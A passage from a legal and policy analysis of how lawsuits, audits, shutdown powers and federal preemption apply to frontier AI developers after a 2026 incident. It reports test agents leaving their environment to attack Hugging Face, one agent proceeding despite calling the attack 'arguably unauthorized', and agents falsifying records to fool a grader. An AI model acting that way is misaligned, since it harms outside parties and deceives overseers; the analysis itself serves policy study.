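The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. The maximum would be $200,000 if it counted 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counted a misleading statement to each of a million Californians. In 2022 a California appeals court approved $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one, counting misleading marketing materials separately. Disgorgement may bring in less money, since a model that OpenAI never sold earned no direct profit.

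OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. As Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with the attorney general. California disputes the claim of cooperation and alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

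A firm has a weak defence if it argues only that its competitors have the same problem. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for lacking radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few other tugs carried them. It was not a nuisance case, but its reasoning that a whole industry can be too careless applies to safety practices generally. The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger as a political argument than as a legal one.

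Four nonprofits have sued under the same law but ask only for an injunction. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. As private plaintiffs, they have to show that they lost money or property, a requirement that does not apply to Bonta.

Other states are investigating OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena in August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and 15 states jointly demanded information from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI "released" an experimental model. OpenAI says the main model was internal, and the difference matters under several of the laws and bills that might apply.

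### An investigation that no audit law required

No American law required an independent audit of OpenAI's safety practices in July 2026, but OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

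OpenAI set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI made no important cuts beyond those they disclosed.

The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, the second time to provide fuller records after they had pointed out gaps. They eventually had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". They also admit that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

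The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did during those days, but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI managed the risk properly. METR has since called for fuller investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes address the causes. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that such investigations could take weeks or months.

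An audit under Illinois's law would mainly have checked whether OpenAI followed its own framework. If OpenAI had promised in that framework to stop a test after an alert like the one on 27 June, the auditor could have reported a violation; otherwise, there might have been none to report.

California's frontier law, SB 53, was in force in July 2026. OpenAI did not have to report the attack as a loss of control, because nobody was hurt. But the law also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records they evaluated. The test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so OpenAI may have had to report the falsification to the state.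 The company could answer that the falsification was small in scale and that the agents were trying to fool a grader.

Bonta did not bring either claim under SB 53, although the law penalizes developers that break their own safety plans. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A nuisance claim could lead to a court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models, which is probably worth more to the state than the penalty.

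### Does the EU's AI Act cover research?

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the requests followed the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organizations. The companies had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the questions concerned security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

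By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and had not opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that it could open one before the end of the month. The maximum fine, 3% of yearly sales, would be $180 million for the hypothetical developer.

Lawyers disagree about whether the act applies, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI was testing, and the model behind most of the attack was for internal use only, so on a plain reading the exclusion applies.

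The Commission has at least three possible replies. One is that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were a real-world setting. However, the act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI planned a trial on Hugging Face, so this argument requires a generous reading of the definition.

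The Commission has a stronger case over any model that was already on the EU market, because the developer must keep assessing and reducing that model's risks after its release. This may apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does not describe as internal-only. OpenAI reports that agents running this model also copied some private data from Hugging Face.

The Commission can also argue that some duties begin before release. A developer has to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training. But a duty to notify the Commission about an unreleased model is much narrower than a duty to contain the model.

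The exclusion is sensible because researchers could hardly work if every experiment had to meet the rules for a finished product. However, it is poorly suited to experiments that affect people outside the laboratory. A pharmaceutical company does not have to license a drug before studying it, but it must still prevent the drug from poisoning people nearby.

### A kill switch bill that might have missed the attack

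Lieu and Moran probably wrote most of the AI Kill Switch Act with dangers other than the attack on Hugging Face in mind, which may explain why it fits this incident so poorly. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

The bill's exception for structured testing might have excluded the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were still working on a structured test, although they had left their controlled environment. Drafters in the U.S. House of Representatives repeated the exception in the definition of a loss of control. OpenAI did not begin stopping its remaining runs until 19 July.

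It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the unreleased model. OpenAI's public products would probably make the company subject to the bill, and an internal model could then count as a covered system if its computing cost was above $100 million. But the bill's tests of revenue and availability refer to "such technology", so OpenAI could argue that each system needs its own customers and $500 million of revenue, which the internal model did not have.

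If the bill had been law and a court had rejected both arguments, OpenAI would have had to report the incident within 15 days, but it disclosed it publicly two days after its alert. The Secretary of Homeland Security could have ordered a shutdown, but OpenAI was already stopping the tests by the time anyone outside the company knew that its agents were responsible.

A shutdown would have helped most on 27 June. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test that day but decided not to. Giving officials a better power to issue orders would not have changed that decision, because no official knew about the alert. A binding plan with conditions set in advance, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, might have changed it.

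### What could an intent-based law have reached?

A rule that punishes only bad aims would probably not have covered OpenAI's conduct. The company wanted its agents to hack only the software in the test, and nothing in its account or METR's suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to attack Hugging Face. Under the Texas act, the state would have to prove that OpenAI developed the system with the intentional aim of encouraging crime, and a test of hacking ability is not enough to prove that.

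The agents' written reasoning is poor evidence of OpenAI's own intent. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside its assignment, but the attack went ahead. There is no sign that anyone at the company read the note in time to stop the agent.

California's allegations describe a lesser degree of fault than wanting to cause harm. The state accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. That describes knowledge of a danger, and perhaps recklessness if managers consciously disregarded it. The staff who saw the message board in May, those who answered the June alert and those who handled the July incident each knew some of the facts. A court might combine what they knew, but that would not show that OpenAI wanted to harm Hugging Face.

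A rule that requires intent could still apply to someone who deliberately released agents to attack a company, or to a criminal who used a public model for the same purpose. Under ordinary fraud law, it could also apply to an executive who knowingly lied about safety to win customers. California has not had to prove intent, because neither of its claims requires it.

OpenAI's position would be worse after a second attack. Before July, it could say that its leaders had not understood what the agents could do. If it now ran a similar model in the same conditions and the agents escaped again, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of recklessness. Even then, a law that required intent would not apply unless someone at OpenAI had wanted the attack.

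## Do the three approaches support or undermine one another?

A firm that faces liability, audits and shutdown powers together may be more careful than one that faces only one of them. But it may cite a passed audit in its defense in court, or avoid tests whose results could help someone sue it. Economists have mostly studied how liability combines with safety regulation, which includes required audits.

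### Two economic models

In Shavell's 1984 model, each firm knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only the range across the industry, so it has to set one minimum level of care for every firm. Liability varies with the harm each firm could cause, but it is too weak because some victims never sue and some firms cannot pay. If the law uses both the minimum standard and liability, every firm meets the minimum, and the threat of damages can lead the more dangerous firms to take more care than it requires.

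Shavell gives an example of firms that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without liability, a regulator would do best to make each firm spend at least $86.12 on care, which is too much for the safest firms and too little for the most dangerous. If firms can also be held liable, the best minimum depends on how strong the threat of damages is.

| Each firm's assets | Chance that a victim sues | Best minimum alongside liability | Firms that spend more than the minimum |
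|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could cause more than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could cause more than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | None |

In the last row, liability is redundant because it would never lead a firm to spend more than about $80, and the minimum is higher than that. The minimum is instead redundant when victims always sue and firms can always pay.

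The developer with $2 billion in assets resembles the case in the last row when the danger is a $10 billion catastrophe, because damages alone would not persuade it to take the $40 million precaution. Liability still encourages it to prevent harms it can pay for, such as an injury to one user. Shavell also assumes that all firms have the same assets, whereas AI developers range from startups to some of the world's richest companies. A legal minimum matters most for the startups, while liability matters most for companies that can pay.

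A regulator may also know things that firms don't, for example because it receives incident reports from all of them. In an extension of the model, the best minimum in the first row rises from $70 to $81 if accidents do $10,000 more harm than firms expect, and falls to zero if they do $10,000 less.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, firms can always pay damages and victims always sue, but firms are liable only if negligent, and they do not know how much care a court will demand.

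Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer should ideally spend $20 million on safety. At that level, $10 million of expected harm remains, and the last $1 million spent prevents $1 million of harm.

- If the developer knows that a court will demand between $19 million and $21 million, it spends $21 million. The small extra cost guarantees that it will never owe damages.
- If the court might demand anything from nothing to $40 million, with every amount equally likely, the last $1 million saves the developer only about $750,000 in expected damages. It therefore stops short of $20 million.

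In the second case, a legal minimum of $10 million is enough to make the developer spend the full $20 million. The developer assumes that no court will demand less than the minimum, so the possible standards now run from $10 million to $40 million, which gives it more reason to be careful. Kolstad and colleagues find that, in general, the best minimum is below the ideal level of care as long as firms are unsure what a court will require. If firms are already too careful, a minimum cannot help and may make them even more careful.

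American courts have hardly begun to decide how much testing a frontier developer owes, so the second case seems closer to AI. That supports a modest audit requirement alongside negligence. Another reason to combine them, given in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, is that damages cannot fully compensate people for death or serious injury.

But the result depends on courts being free to demand more than the minimum. If spending $10 million were a complete defence, the developer would spend only that much.

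### Is a passed audit a defence?

American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. A developer could show a jury a favourable audit report, and the victim could reply that a careful company would have done more. The report's value depends on what the auditor checked. A finding that the developer followed its own plan, as in Illinois, would persuade a jury less than a finding by an independent verification organization (IVO) that the plan was adequate. Even the IVO's finding might not cover the danger that hurt the victim.

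Congress can make compliance a stronger defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst during heart treatment. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred the suit because the Food and Drug Administration had approved that particular device after a detailed review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the agency had cleared mainly because it resembled one already on sale. No American audit law or bill discussed here involves government approval of a specific model's design, so an AI developer would have a weak argument under *Riegel*.

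Texas has a rule between these extremes. If a product's design meets a mandatory federal safety standard that covers the risk that caused the harm, Texas courts presume that the manufacturer is not liable, but the victim can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate. If Congress passed the Frontier Act, developers would probably claim this presumption. A court might refuse to apply it because the bill mostly regulates how a company manages risk rather than how it designs a product.

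A failed audit does not prove negligence. Breaking a safety statute can count as negligence in many states, but in Illinois it is only initial evidence of negligence, which the company can rebut. An auditor's criticism is weaker evidence still, because the auditor may be wrong or may have criticised something lawful.

The victim must also connect the failure to the injury. An auditor's finding that a developer published a report late does not help someone whose bank account an AI agent emptied. But if the auditor warned that the developer could not stop its agents from reaching the internet, and the agent then did so, the audit report could decide the case. It would show what the developer should have fixed and that its managers knew about the problem.

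### Can a victim get the audit report?

Plaintiffs in American lawsuits can usually demand any relevant document that is not privileged. Companies often try to protect investigations from disclosure by having a law firm commission them. Capital One's lawyers had requested a consultant's report on a data breach, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. By the same reasoning, an annual audit required by law would be even harder to protect.

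Some companies have asked courts to recognise a privilege for honest self-criticism. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews. The court said that companies already have enough reasons to carry out such reviews, including avoiding lawsuits.

The U.S. House text of the Frontier Act exempts assessment reports from freedom of information requests. But it creates no privilege in court, and it requires developers and IVOs to keep the full reports for at least five years. A victim suing the developer could therefore demand its copy, though a judge would probably restrict who could see trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.

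Audits may be less candid if they can be used in lawsuits. A developer's lawyers may ask the auditor to replace "the company ignored this risk" with something vaguer, or staff may explain problems aloud instead of writing them down. But a legal privilege that kept audits secret could protect a developer from people its product had hurt. In the medical device study, lawsuits followed public reports of injuries but not hidden ones.

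Aviation law offers a compromise. In a suit for damages, a plaintiff cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's final report on a crash, including its view of the probable cause, but can use the investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI would protect an auditor's opinions and recommendations but let a victim see test results, alerts and records of what the developer did. The boundary would be hard to draw when an audit's main finding is a judgement, such as whether a safety plan was adequate.

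### Does an intent rule reward firms that do not test?

Under a pure intent rule, a test result cannot make an honest company liable. But a bad result gives the attorney general possible evidence of intent, since a manager who saw it and kept the tool may have wanted that outcome. A company that never tests leaves less evidence of this kind. Under a negligence rule, not testing can count against the company, because failing to run an ordinary test can itself be careless.

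Texas partly corrects this by giving a defence to a defendant that finds a violation through its own testing. The defence is most useful to a large company that discovers a rogue employee's bad intentions. A company whose managers all had lawful aims has no violation to discover, so the defence gives it little extra reason to test. The wording of the defence also does not require the company to fix what it finds, though a court might hesitate to excuse a company that knowingly continued the violation. The separate 60-day cure period does require a fix.

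The bigger gap is that Texas cannot protect a company from other laws. A rejected applicant could demand the same test results for a federal discrimination suit, where she doesn't have to prove intent. So the company may still decide that it is safer not to test its system.

Federal lending law deals with this more directly. A lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination can keep certain results out of a discrimination case if it takes appropriate corrective action, but it loses this privilege if it uses the results in its own defence. The privilege is narrow and does not cover the loan files themselves. A similar rule for hiring tools would give employers a better reason to test than the Texas defence does, and would protect them only if they corrected the problem. But an applicant the tool had already rejected might lose her best evidence.

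### After a shutdown order

A government shutdown order shows that officials thought a system was dangerous, but it doesn't prove a victim's claim that the system was defective, because the legal tests differ. Under the Kill Switch bill, officials could act because a system hid a capability from its monitors, even if the product that injured the victim had worked normally. Commerce based its June 2026 letter to Anthropic on export rules and did not decide whether the company's models were defective.

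Federal courts can admit factual findings from an official investigation unless the findings seem untrustworthy. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the conclusions of a military report on a plane crash. A final order under the Frontier Act, with written facts and reasons, would be more likely to reach a jury than a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement.

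Liability law gives a developer a reason to stop its system voluntarily after an accident, before officials order it to. Under federal evidence rules, a plaintiff generally cannot use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, but many courts do not extend this rule to measures that a government forced on the defendant. The incentive is weaker in California, whose courts do not apply the rule to strict product liability.

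Under the EU's new product liability directive, courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider a recall or other safety intervention by an authority. According to the preamble, such an intervention does not by itself create a presumption that the product was defective.

#### Who pays if the order was a mistake?

The Frontier Act's section on emergency orders provides no compensation to developers or their customers, and existing law would seldom provide any. In 1989 federal inspectors reported traces of cyanide in two Chilean grapes, and the government temporarily kept Chilean fruit off the market. Growers and importers sued, alleging careless laboratory testing. In *Fisher Bros. Sales v. United States* (1995), a federal appeals court rejected their claims because the government is immune from suits over officials' policy decisions. A developer could instead claim that the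 order took its property, for which the Constitution requires compensation, but courts rarely accept this claim for a temporary safety restriction.

A hospital that lost a service probably couldn't recover its losses from the developer either, because supply contracts often excuse a company when a government order prevents it from performing. In practice, each business would bear its own loss.

This may make officials too willing to issue orders, since somebody else pays. But paying for every order that later looks unnecessary would make them too cautious. In the earlier example, where a shutdown costs $200 million, about 24 of 25 orders at the 4% threshold would turn out unnecessary. The government would owe an average of about $192 million per order, even if officials had made every decision correctly. It would be fairer to pay only when officials lacked adequate evidence at the time.

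Under the Frontier Act, someone would also have to decide whether they did. If the Secretary of Commerce let a mistaken provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer might never get a court ruling on it.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

Some proposals would limit developers' liability in exchange for certification or disclosure. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given a developer a defence against injury claims if a private body had certified its model. The RISE Act in Congress offers a similar exchange, but would require developers to publish technical information instead of obtaining a certificate.

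Such a bargain works like a negligence rule, except that the certifier, not a court, decides how much care is enough. The developer with $2 billion in assets expects to pay $20 million in damages if it doesn't take the precaution, so it would not want a certificate that required the $40 million precaution. As under negligence, a developer would need more than $4 billion in assets for the protection to be worth the cost.

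If the certifier required only a $5 million audit that ignored the precaution, the developer would pay $5 million to avoid $20 million in expected damages, and the chance of catastrophe would stay at 1%. If the catastrophe happened, victims could not claim the $2 billion in damages. Exempting certified developers from liability is therefore good for the public only if the certifier's standard is demanding, and it removes the pressure to do more than the standard requires. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would preserve some of that pressure, because a victim could still show that the certifier had missed an obvious danger.

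#### A shield for the auditor

Congress has also considered protecting auditors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a draft bill from June 2026 under which IVOs would be "immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited." The summary mentions no exceptions. The Frontier Act, which grew out of that draft, limits the immunity to harm from catastrophic risks and adds an exception for wilful misconduct.

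That exception is very narrow. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A victim must show, among other things, that the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, which is close to the highest level of fault. An IVO that followed its duties and the government's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Someone who lost only property could never sue an IVO.

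The immunity does not cover the bill's yearly compliance auditors. They answer an easier question than IVOs do but would have less legal protection, although a third party harmed by the model might struggle to show that the auditor owed them a duty.

An IVO would probably be too small to compensate many victims. One with $50 million could cover less than 1% of the $8 billion that the developer in the example could not pay. The stronger argument for holding IVOs liable is that the threat of losing $50 million might make them more careful. A cap on damages, such as ten times the IVO's fee, would keep part of that threat without making the work uninsurable.

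### Could federal law displace the states' rules?

These combinations also depend on which government makes the rules. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, created a task force to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

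An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. Congress has more power but has been reluctant to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

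The June draft would have overridden state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but only for three years. It expressly preserved general laws, common law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws on the use of AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

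Section 9 of the Frontier Act, as introduced in July, has no expiry date but covers a narrower subject. It bans "new substantive obligations" only on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and only where these concern catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets, so the ban evidently applies to existing laws too, despite the word "new".

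| State law or action | Likely effect of section 9 as introduced |
|---|---|
| Safety plans, audits and incident reports under the three states' frontier laws | Displaced |
| Ordinary negligence and product liability suits | Survive as general law |
| Texas's ban on AI built to discriminate | Survives, because it is outside the three areas |
| New York City's bias audits and Colorado's notices | Survive, because they do not concern catastrophic risk |
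| Laws protecting children from AI systems | Survive under an express exception |
| California's proposed power to order shutdowns | Probably survives, because the section does not mention shutdowns |
| Texas's request that an evaluator approve OpenAI's new models | Uncertain |

Unlike the June draft, section 9 does not mention common law remedies. This could matter because the Supreme Court has sometimes counted a tort duty as a state "requirement", as it did in *Riegel*. If a jury found a developer negligent for not hiring an outside auditor, the developer could argue that the verdict imposed a new audit duty. The victim would have the better argument, because section 9 protects generally applicable requirements and negligence applies to everyone. But if section 9 had displaced the Illinois act, she could no longer rely on a breach of that act.

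The Texas request is harder to classify. Texas sued OpenAI under a general consumer law, but the order it wants would impose outside evaluation on one AI developer. OpenAI could argue that section 9 forbids such an order.

### A federal floor

The revision that Trahan's office outlined on 19 November 2026 would make section 9 a minimum standard, so states could keep stricter laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a bill that prevented states from exceeding federal standards.

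A federal floor lets states go further, but courts would have to decide what counts as more protective. Illinois's audit covers more of the developer's duties than the Frontier Act's yearly audit, but the Frontier Act has much larger penalties. Illinois would also cover some firms that the federal audit rule would miss, such as one with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years. A developer might have to comply with both laws while the courts decided.

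#### The case for one set of rules

Companies argue that they cannot follow dozens of different rules. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would increase tax revenue. That figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the few frontier laws that section 9 would displace.

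The stronger argument is that a developer selling the same frontier model across the country may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, although voters in other states had no say in them. Separate audits of the same safety plan could also take up scarce experts' time without finding anything new. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Jay Obernolte as saying that the Frontier Act would give developers "clear rules of the road".

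#### The case for letting states experiment

States have acted while Congress has not, and a state's mistakes affect fewer people than national ones. If Congress had copied New York City's law on hiring tools in 2021 and barred alternatives, the whole country might have had the same weak audits. A state law can also address dangers that a federal regulator overlooks or chooses not to pursue.

However, researchers can learn less from state experiments about frontier developers than about employers. They can compare hiring in a state that requires bias audits with hiring in one that does not. A frontier developer usually has one safety plan for the whole company, so an Illinois audit would affect its models in every state and leave no unaffected group for comparison. Uniform rules therefore make more sense for the safety of frontier models than for the many ways people use them. Even for frontier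 safety, a federal floor would let a state add a protection that Congress had missed, whereas under a ceiling only Congress could add it.
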